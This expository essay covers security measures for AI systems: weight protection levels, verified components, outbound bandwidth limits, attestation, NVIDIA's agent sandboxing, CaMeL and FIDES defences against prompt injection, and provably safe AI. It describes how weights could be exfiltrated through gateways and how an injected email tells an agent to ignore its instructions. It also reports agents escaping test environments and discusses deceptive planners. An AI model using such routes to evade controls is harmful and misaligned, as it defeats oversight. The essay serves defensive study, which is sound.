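The attacker may be a spy, a criminal, an employee or an AI system. In their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat a model that sabotages research or copies itself elsewhere as a kind of insider. They expect defences against foreign intelligence services to largely work against such a model too, but their draft includes no defences designed specifically for it.

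### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system can probably stop. The researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the RAND study. The measures in this table are RAND's examples, except those for SL5, which come from Thiergart and colleagues.

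| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access control, encrypted weights where practical |
| SL2 | Most professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard |
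| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, which can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions | No connection to outside networks, only signed code near the weights |

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues imagine an operation comparable to 1,000 experts with skills years ahead of public research, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

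There is little public evidence about which security levels developers meet. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and that weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Any developer that does this falls short of RAND's SL2 benchmark on that point. SL5 is probably years away for everyone, since Thiergart's task force aims only to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The task force says that some of the work, such as buildings and new chips, has to start years in advance.

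### An AI server, part by part

When a server starts, the first code to run is *firmware*, software stored in the machine's chips. A root of trust, such as an OpenTitan chip, checks the firmware's signature. If the root of trust were proved correct, an attacker could not start the machine with altered firmware. This matters because altered firmware can survive a fresh installation of the operating system. In 2018, Amazon's engineers and academic colleagues reported proving that the initial boot code in Amazon's data centres was memory safe. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, has written some of its firmware in SPARK, a language whose tools can prove that a program has no buffer overflows. But memory safety is not enough, as the flaw in Caliptra's Rust firmware showed. A server's network cards, disks and management chips also have their own firmware, much of it closed, and there is far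 too much of it to verify.

A cloud server then usually starts a hypervisor. SeKVM and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine have proofs that their small cores keep virtual machines apart, but the software around those cores remains unverified. The hypervisor also has to set up the IOMMU correctly, because *accelerators*, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, can access memory directly.

The accelerator's driver, which normally runs inside the kernel, turns requests from programs into commands for the chip. A verified driver would guarantee that no request, however malformed, could take over the kernel or make the chip read another program's memory. No driver for a modern AI chip seems to have a proof like seL4's. Such drivers have hundreds of thousands of lines of code and change with each generation of hardware. Linux developers are writing Nova, a driver for NVIDIA's chips, in Rust,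 which should prevent many memory errors, but Nova still depends on NVIDIA's closed firmware inside the chip.

The machine-learning framework, such as PyTorch, runs above the driver and organises the calculations for training and running a model. PyTorch and the libraries it relies on contain millions of lines of code, mostly in C++ and Python. A verified framework would compute exactly the function that the developers specified, but the proof would not show whether the resulting model is honest or safe. Frameworks written in Rust, such as Candle and Burn, often call the same unverified C++ libraries for speed. Replacing one small part can help more than rewriting everything. PyTorch's traditional file format can contain instructions that run when someone loads a model, so a downloaded model may carry an attack. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and their descriptions, and its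 main library is written in Rust.

A gateway at the network boundary decides which messages may enter or leave. A verified gateway would guarantee that every outgoing message obeys the rules. Microsoft already uses one part of such a gateway, verified code that reads incoming messages, in the virtual network switch of its hypervisor. Its tool EverParse generates this code with proofs of memory safety and correctness. Designers can make a gateway much easier to verify by allowing only a few simple kinds of message instead of every feature of the web's protocols.

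The key store holds the secret keys that decrypt the weights and sign software. It is the best candidate for a full proof because it needs only a few operations. In 2022, Kaashoek, Zeldovich and their colleague Anish Athalye verified several simple devices of this kind down to their circuits. They proved that the devices' outputs, including their timing, reveal no more than the specification allows. A commercial key service needs much more software than this, because it also has to manage thousands of users, back up its data and recover from failures.

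### Compartments for the large parts, proofs for the small ones

The engineers of the Unmanned Little Bird kept Linux in virtual machines and verified the components that confined it and checked its commands. AI developers could divide a server similarly, with the framework, driver and accelerator in one compartment without a network connection, the gateway in a second and the key store in a third. They would verify the gateway, the key store and the software that keeps the compartments apart.

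Suppose an attacker submits a malformed picture that exploits a flaw in the framework. On an ordinary server, the attacker could open a connection to another computer and start copying the weights. On the divided server, the framework can only pass messages to the gateway, which accepts nothing but answers of a permitted format and size. The attacker also can't take the signing keys, because the framework has no access to them. (The key store is safest on a separate chip, since compartments that share a processor may leak secrets through timing.)

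But the attacker can still read the weights, because the framework needs them to compute its answers. The amount the attacker can steal now depends on how much data the gateway lets out.

Thiergart and colleagues propose a stricter version of this division. They would keep the weights in a *weight enclave*, a group of machines in a single building that run only a minimal set of tested and signed software. AI systems could run research experiments on machines outside the enclave. The accelerators would decrypt data internally and encrypt it again before passing it to the rest of the server, so that even a compromised operating system could not read the weights.

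Existing chips fall short of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely partly on the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code. They also warn that an attacker might combine several individually permitted operations to extract the weights. One remedy is to allow only a fixed set of accelerator programs and verify that no combination of them can leak the weights.

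### The arithmetic of an outbound limit

RAND notes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, while most of what a model sends out is text. Developers can use this difference. If the weights have size *S* and at most *r* bytes a day may leave, the time *T* needed to copy them out is at least

*T* = *S* / *r*.

At a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying one terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days, compared with about 13 minutes over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the defenders discover the theft after 30 days, the thief has 3% of the weights, which is probably useless. A limit enforced by a separate device works even if the attacker controls the framework, the driver and the operating system.

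The specification for such a device is short. For every day *d*,

bytes sent on day *d* ≤ 10⁹.

A counter and a comparison are enough to enforce this limit, so engineers could verify the whole device or build it from very simple circuits. They would also have to make sure that every connection passes through the device. Two separate gateways with the same limit would halve the time to 500 days.

An attacker can also shrink the weights. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and rounding the weights to 4 bits usually makes a model only slightly worse. A terabyte of weights then becomes 250 gigabytes, which takes 250 days to send at one gigabyte a day.

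A public service is harder to protect because it has to send out much more data. If ten million people each receive 4,000 bytes of text a day, the outgoing limit must be at least 40 gigabytes a day. An attacker who could use all of that could copy a terabyte of weights in 25 days. If the gateway lets out only plausible answers to customers, the attacker has to hide the weights inside those answers, and would need 2,500 days if 1% of the traffic could carry hidden data. Thiergart and colleagues partly avoid this problem by designing for models that developers use internally, mainly to automate AI research.

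When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it had installed "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", meaning early limits on the rate of outgoing data. It expected to eventually lower these limits enough to make it very difficult to copy the model's weights before anyone noticed, which suggests that the first limits did not achieve this. OpenAI's 2024 account of its research computers describes a restriction on destinations instead, with the network blocking all outgoing traffic except to approved addresses.

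Tight limits also make research harder. Under the SL5 draft, developers would have to carry larger batches of data between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across several distant sites might then be infeasible, and list this as an open question.

A limit on the volume of outgoing data doesn't protect secrets that take up little space. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on some of the methods and know-how that improve AI systems in a brief conversation, or read them off a screen. A competitor can also collect a model's ordinary answers and train an imitation on them. And an agent needs very little data to attack an outside system. The attack on FreeBSD that Claude Mythos Preview wrote took only six requests.

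### Confidential computing and attestation

Encryption normally protects data on disks and networks, but a program must decrypt data in memory to use it. *Confidential computing* keeps that memory encrypted with keys inside the processor. According to Infosecurity Magazine, AMD's version prevents both the hypervisor and the cloud company's administrators from reading a virtual machine's data. A developer could therefore run a model on rented servers without trusting everyone who manages them.

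The developer still needs to know that the right software is running before sending it the weights. *Attestation*, a signed report from hardware, provides this information:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a *hash* of its software. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one byte of the input. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The developer's key store sends the machine a fresh random number, so that an attacker cannot reuse an old report.
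3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a private key, which the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The key store checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones. If they match, it releases the key that decrypts the weights.

Attestation stops an administrator from secretly replacing the approved software with a version that copies the weights, but it does not show that the approved software is correct. If the framework had a buffer overflow when the developer approved it, the report will still match the list of approved measurements. The report also stays the same if an attacker later exploits the overflow, because the processor measured the software only at the start. Attestation is therefore most useful when the measured software is small and formally verified.

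Remote attestation depends on the hardware keeping its signing key secret. In 2025, researchers placed a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted a key that let them forge attestation reports, an attack they called TEE.fail. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial confidential computing does not aim to stop physical attacks. A cloud company's technicians have the access such attacks need, so developers still need guarded buildings.

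### What a TRACE record contains

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed common format for attested records of what AI agents do. It combines existing standards. The security company OPAQUE introduced it in June 2026 with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute in Abu Dhabi. In August, OPAQUE transferred it to a neutral host (Linux Foundation, 2026). The first version was still a draft.

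PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* gives the example of an agent that processes payments. Its signed record includes:

- a hash of the model's weights;
- the measurement of the software and the type of processor;
- a hash of the policy, with a note that the system was enforcing it;
- a hash of the log of the agent's three tool calls.

A bank's auditor could use this record to check that nobody had replaced the policy or edited the log afterwards. Because the developer won't hand over the model's weights, the auditor can check whether the model was the approved one only by comparing the weights' hash with a trusted published value.

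Even if every signature is valid, the policy may be bad or the log incomplete. If the policy allowed payments to anyone, the record will still confirm that the agent obeyed it. If faulty software missed a tool call, the hash will still match the incomplete log. *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), a set of conference slides, similarly says that hardware attestation covers the integrity of the code and its environment, while application-level policy needs separate controls. The record itself does not control agents, and its proof of what they did is only as complete as the log, although OPAQUE's chief executive told Infosecurity Magazine that TRACE would let people control what agents may do and prove what they did.

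### Keeping logs and training data intact

Logs are easier to protect than weights because nobody has to change an entry after writing it. A program can link each entry to the previous one. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry and *H* computes a hash, the program calculates

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Changing the third entry changes *h*₃ and therefore every later value. An attacker could recompute them all, so the system must regularly send the latest value to a separate machine that the attacker does not control. TRACE can use a public register for this. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes hardware protection for monitoring logs. But the links protect only what the system has already recorded. Once attackers control the program that writes the log, they can add false entries.

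Training data is harder to secure. Hashes and signatures can show that the data did not change after the developer approved it, but not that it was harmless when approved. A framework verified to follow its specification would still train on poisoned data. Thiergart and colleagues call for automatic checks and human review of all outside data, but they consider detecting cleverly poisoned data an unsolved research problem.

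### OpenShell and Sentry

In 2026, several leading AI developers reported that agents had left their test environments and reached systems they were not supposed to access. The evidence from OpenAI points to both software flaws and wrong configuration. Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports that one breach involved software vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI later paused work on its most capable models while it closed gaps in its network restrictions. A verified kernel could remove some of the vulnerabilities, but it would not have closed those gaps, because even a perfectly verified kernel enforces the policy it is given, whether or not that policy is right.

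NVIDIA cited such incidents when it launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. In its launch post, NVIDIA (2026) compares the platform to web browsers, which became safer when they isolated pages instead of trusting the people who wrote them. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes two controls: OpenShell, open-source software that confines the agent, and Sentry, which monitors the agent from a separate chip.

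Suppose an agent has permission to read a company's code repository but tries to change it. NVIDIA's description of OpenShell and its post *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, by NVIDIA (2026), explain the safeguards in its way:

1. The agent runs in a sandbox that restricts its files and network access. The restrictions also apply to any programs the agent writes or starts.
2. Requests to the network go to a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor can allow a read and block a write to the same service.
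3. The supervisor holds the real passwords and keys and adds them only to permitted requests, so the agent has none to steal or misuse.
4. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a network chip with its own processor, which sits on the only path between the agent and its model. Sentry inspects their messages and can cut off the agent, even if the agent has taken over the server's main operating system.

OpenShell also has a *policy prover*, which deals with configuration errors directly. Let *P* be the set of actions a policy allows and *B* the set the operator considers acceptable. The prover has to show that

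*P* ⊆ *B*.

The prover searches for an action that the policy allows (in *P*) but that is out of bounds (not in *B*). If *B* contains only reads of the repository and the policy allows every request to the repository's service, the prover will find a write and show it to the operator. If it proves that no such action exists, the policy is within bounds. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, connects the method to earlier proofs about access policies in Amazon's cloud. The method uses Z3, an automatic solver.

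The proof covers only permissions as the prover models them. A flaw in the code of the sandbox, the supervisor or the underlying kernel, which is usually Linux, could still let a forbidden action through. Sentry is meant to be the second barrier, but its gateway is based on Envoy, a large C++ program. The operator can also choose *B* badly or leave the system itself unsecured. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* reports that OpenShell's central management service could start without authentication until version 0.1.6, a month after the launch.

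NVIDIA tested OpenShell in ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions in which agents tried to get write access to a protected repository, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions about proposed policy changes and wrongly approved one, a malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent changed the repository.

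This is encouraging, but twelve sessions is a small sample. If agents could break through in one session out of five, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no breach in twelve. The one mistaken approval is also hard to interpret. If OpenShell rejected the policy because it was malformed, a well-formed policy with the same permissions might have passed. The test falls well short of supporting NVIDIA's claim, reported by Digital Trends, that the platform could have prevented OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

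There is less evidence for Sentry. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* notes that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers and that the company had given few details about its promise to contain agents within milliseconds. Sentry also does not monitor all traffic directly. In some of NVIDIA's systems, the machines that train a model together exchange data over a separate network called InfiniBand. According to the technology reseller WWT, this traffic does not pass through BlueField-4, so an outbound limit on BlueField-4 would not apply to it.

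Both systems restrict actions, and companies have to write the rules themselves. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* points out that the platform will not automatically stop a model from deceiving people or making mistakes. An agent with permission to edit a company's code could add a subtle flaw without breaking any access rule.

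## Limiting an AI whose own behaviour is unproved

Suppose an AI agent is allowed to read one mailbox and send messages to a company's staff. If the operating system and the network gateway are verified and correctly configured, the agent cannot open the payroll files or write to an outsider, whatever it tries. But it can still send the staff a false message. A proof about the computer shows which actions are possible, but not whether the AI model will use the permitted ones wisely or honestly.

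Narrow permissions help, and capabilities are a natural way to grant them. An agent whose only capabilities are for one mailbox and one outgoing address cannot access anything else, even if an attacker takes it over. But many useful tasks require permissions that are dangerous together. An assistant that sees private documents, reads mail from strangers and can send messages could leak the documents using only permitted actions. According to IO+'s *This action is fine, except after that one* (2026), the security researcher Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". To make such an assistant safer, the operator has to control how data moves between permitted actions, which is the purpose of information-flow labels.

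### An email with hidden instructions

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical attack. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to the attacker. A language model receives the request and the emails as one text, so it may follow the instruction in the email. Researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. Developers train models to resist it and filter the models' input, but these defences sometimes fail.

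Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025, assume that an email can fool a language model and limit what happens next. CaMeL uses two models. The *privileged* model sees the user's request but never the emails, and the *quarantined* model reads the emails but has no tools. The Project X task would go roughly like this:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program:

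```python
mails = find_emails("Project X")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise the progress", mails)
send_email(manager, summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which contains no AI, runs the program. It fetches the emails and stores them in `mails`, where the privileged model can't see them.
3. The quarantined model reads the emails, including the hidden instruction. It may be fooled, but it can only return text, which the interpreter stores in `summary`.
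4. The interpreter sends the summary to the manager. The program contains no other `send_email` call, and nothing in an email can add one.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *control-flow integrity* for the property that only trusted information, including the user's request, determines which tool calls the plan can contain.

A fixed plan is not enough if an email supplies one of the details. Suppose the user had asked the agent to send the summary to an address that Bob gave in an email. The hidden instruction could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy checks the tags before each tool call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Unless the attacker is permitted to read every email used in the summary, the policy can block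 the message. CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities, but unlike CHERI's capabilities, the tags describe data and do not grant access.

In FIDES, a single planner, like most agents, chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. Every piece of data has a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. Labels combine as they do in SAFE, so only people who may read all the emails used in a summary may read the summary.

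On the Project X task, FIDES would work as follows:

1. The planner asks for the emails. Their text is untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks an isolated model to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable, which is also untrusted.
3. The planner asks to send the second variable to the manager. It has seen nothing untrusted so far, so the policy accepts its choice of tool and recipient.

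A FIDES planner may also open a variable. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies this as the main difference from CaMeL, whose plan cannot depend on what the tools return. If the planner opens the emails, the hidden instruction may cause it to try to send the top email to the attacker. But its context is now untrusted, so the policy blocks the call.

Some tasks require giving the planner a little information about untrusted data. If the user wants any meeting request added to the calendar, the planner's next step depends on whether the data contains one. FIDES can restrict the isolated model to a yes or no answer and pass that to the planner. An attacker can then still cause or prevent a calendar entry, but a one-bit answer is too small to carry a new instruction. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests.

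They proved that labels of this kind can enforce *explicit secrecy*. Let *g* be the combined effect of the actions an agent took in one run, and let *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ mean that two starting states differ only in secrets. The property requires that

*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ ⇒ *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

This covers secrets that the agent copies into its messages, but not implicit flows, in which an outsider infers a secret from the agent's choice of actions. Implicit flows are left out because *g* takes that choice as given. Non-interference would cover both, but Costa and colleagues considered it too strict for agents, because an agent that had read a secret could then use hardly any publicly visible tool.

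### What the defences cost

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments and a set of attacks hidden in the data. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an unprotected agent and none against any agent with policy checks. The next table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack.

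| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (team chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent subject to the same checks. Its task completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no checks.

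Part of this loss comes from GPT-4o, which often mixed up variable names or failed to use the isolated model. With o1, a stronger model, the lead over the basic agent with checks doubled to 16%. The rest of the loss is harder to avoid. Many of the failed banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy has to block because an attack has the same form. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of the tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on data it finds along the way.

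Published results for CaMeL disagree. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system completed 59 and let four attacks through.

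CaMeL's results probably depend a lot on the set-up. Its planner has to write code that processes a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results. They then tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which several agents cooperate. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

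AgentDojo is also becoming too easy as a test of security. In a version for several agents, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might well succeed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information the agent needs, such as the text of a bill it is supposed to pay, so even an agent that ignores the attack cannot finish the task. The argument about CaMeL's structure is better evidence for it, but researchers have since found gaps in that argument.

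### Gaps in the guarantee

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL agents that are each secure alone can be insecure together. In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent gets the data from a database agent and passes a summary to a notification agent. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating and database agents treat this instruction as untrusted data and keep to their plans. But the coordinating agent pastes the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's privileged model then reads the hidden instruction and adds the email to its plan.

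One remedy is to give agents separate channels for instructions and data, and to have the interpreter keep tool output out of the instruction channel. In tests with 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the separate channels. The change reduced the share of AssetOpsBench tasks completed by another 3.2 percentage points.

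CaMeL's interpreter can also miss implicit flows, as Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge in discussing a critique by Garby and others. Consider this plan:

```python
recipient = manager
if email_says_urgent:
    recipient = deputy
```

If the email does not claim to be urgent, the second assignment never runs and `recipient` may keep its trusted tag, even though the email's author decided its value. SAFE's rule for writes after a branch on a secret addresses the same problem.

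Even with perfect tags, an attacker may influence which branch of its plan an agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, calls this attack *branch steering*. For example, a web page can show a fake button that leads the agent into a dangerous branch of its plan. The attacker can't add steps, but a plan for a complicated website has to contain many steps already.

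Nikolaou and colleagues developed CaMeLoT to examine a whole plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a finite set of states and checks rules about the order of events, such as

always (isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host)),

which means that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If some path through the plan breaks the rule, the tool returns that path and the model can repair the plan. CaMeLoT treats every loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans. It also needs a person or a model to state the right rule.

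### Harm that breaks no rule

In the Project X task, the hidden instruction could tell the quarantined model to write an empty or misleading summary. The agent would send it to the right person by the right route, and neither CaMeL nor FIDES would block it. An operator could forbid untrusted text in messages, but then the agent could not summarise email. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) lists checking the meaning of free-form content as an open question for its own defence.

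Bad decisions can also come from trusted data. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions, which were untrusted, and gave the planner the amounts and dates. The planner classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. Costa and colleagues found that this broke no policy, since all the data the planner had received was trusted.

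Both systems also assume that the planner acts in the user's interest. A deceptive model could respond to an innocent request with a harmful plan, and both systems would treat every instruction in that plan as trusted. The interpreter or policy engine would still enforce rules about who may read a document, so the model could not send the document to an outsider. It could, however, lie about the document's contents to the people who are allowed to read it.

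### The argument for provably safe AI

Whether an action does harm depends on its consequences, which access rules don't describe. Some researchers therefore want proofs about what an AI's actions do to the world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make an ambitious case for this, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, i.e. AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

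1. An AI's calculations endanger people only if they lead to harmful actions in the world.
2. People, with help from AI, can state precisely which actions are acceptable.
3. Secure hardware can demand a proof that an action is acceptable before allowing it.
4. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, and checking a proof is cheap.
5. People can therefore safely use an AI that they neither understand nor trust.

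Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proving systems safe is the only way to be sure of controlling AGI, because a hostile AGI would very likely find any weakness that nobody had proved absent. In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to design and spread a virus. DNA synthesis machines would not make the virus without a proof that it was safe, AI chips would not run uncertified programs, and drones would not fly. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to discover useful methods and rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof, an extension of Necula's proof-carrying code. They do not expect anyone to verify large neural networks directly.

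The fourth step has gained support since 2023, when its proponents conceded that AI could not yet do all the proving they needed. AI agents have now written most of the proof for the xv6 kernel. Proof checkers have had faults, but people can repair those and run a second checker. However, the xv6 proof started from a detailed model of a processor and a specification that two people could write. The second and third steps require a similar model and specification for the world outside the computer.

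Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide this task into three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then shows that the AI meets the specification in the model, either with a full proof or with a limit on the probability of failure. For an AI system *A*, a world model *M* and a specification *S*, the verifier might show that

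P(*A* violates *S* in *M*) ≤ δ,

where δ is a risk that society has agreed to accept. The verifier can also check single outputs, so the AI itself may remain a black box.

Dalrymple and colleagues start from the premise that testing cannot provide this level of assurance. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. The premise is convincing, and the history of fuzzing supports it, but it shows only that testing is insufficient. The alternative still needs an adequate model and specification.

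### Modelling people and biology

A DNA synthesis machine that required proof of safety before making a new sequence would need a model of how that sequence affects human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about cells that physics does not supply. They also concede that human behaviour is harder still, since an accurate model of it that people could understand would itself amount to an AGI. This difficulty matters even for an AI that can only talk, because the harm a message does depends on how its reader reacts.

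One of their replies is to model people loosely. The model lists everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and the verifier has to show that the AI is safe in every case. For example, a self-driving car could assume only that pedestrians move no faster than three metres a second. If it needs two seconds to stop, it is safe as long as its stopping path stays more than six metres from everyone. This proof does not rely on psychology, but as with FIDES, the cautious rule makes the system less useful, because the car could not use most city streets.

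They also want the model to include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a guarantee over *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million gives 99.9%, while one in a thousand gives 37%. Someone also has to estimate ε, and for cells or people that estimate must come largely from observation. It may therefore fail when conditions change, which is one of the weaknesses of testing that the proposal was meant to avoid.

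A third reply is that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is only partly persuasive, because a dangerous AI needs to predict that one plan will work, whereas the verifier has to rule out every serious side effect. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form nobody can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (none) to level 5 (a guarantee that holds in all possible worlds), and a trained simulator that people cannot understand reaches only level 1.

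Researchers disagree about how far learning can help. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), which sets out a vision for future research, argues that agents could verify their plans against learned models whose errors researchers can measure. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or control can still lead to unsafe decisions.

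### Defining harm

Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

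One proposal is to start with specifications for particular uses. A car can have rules about collisions, and a medical research system can have a limit on how dangerous its molecules may be. These rules are easier to check than "harm", but they can leave gaps like those in the sorting specification. A DNA synthesis machine could reject any order that shares a long stretch with a known dangerous sequence. Engineers could verify that check today, but it would accept a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. A neural network could instead decide what counts as harm within an otherwise formal specification, but the guarantee would then again depend on an unproved model.

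Tegmark and Omohundro agree that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to specify and recommend beginning with computer security. They consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. However, that specification would still let in a thief with a stolen password, because the password is a valid credential.

### Proofs that hold only in the model

Tegmark and Omohundro write that hardware could make it physically impossible to break a rule. A proof establishes this only for a mathematical model of the hardware, and most such models leave out Rowhammer and altered chips. Their scheme also depends on every supplier of powerful chips and DNA machines taking part, because a criminal could otherwise buy equipment that doesn't require proofs.

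Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, raised more basic doubts before either proposal appeared. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him as saying that a proof of safety might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories, and that a provable design would probably need an infeasible amount of computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer to the first point: current physics is extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and the specification can require the system to stay within them. They address the second by using simplified models and checking the AI's outputs instead of its inner workings, but they acknowledge that the amount of computation required remains a main difficulty for physics-based models.

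They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit. Morrisett valued formal models for the same reason. When Muehlhauser asked him about applying proofs to intelligent, autonomous systems, he said he hadn't thought much about it. He suspected the first real challenge would be to find models that include more failures than can actually happen but are still simple enough to work with, much as cryptographers model attackers. The pedestrian rule is a model of this kind. It is much less clear what such a model would contain for advice to a person or for a new virus.

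The proposal is therefore most plausible in narrow domains, where engineers already have good models. Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft controllers and collision avoidance in robots, and would accept weaker models for the parts of a system that deal with people. Dalrymple also set up a programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British public research agency, to develop the approach. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI's proposed actions against a world model and a specification, and to try it on problems such as balancing an electricity grid. The physics of a grid is well understood and its operators can state limits on voltage and frequency, so both the model and the specification are feasible.
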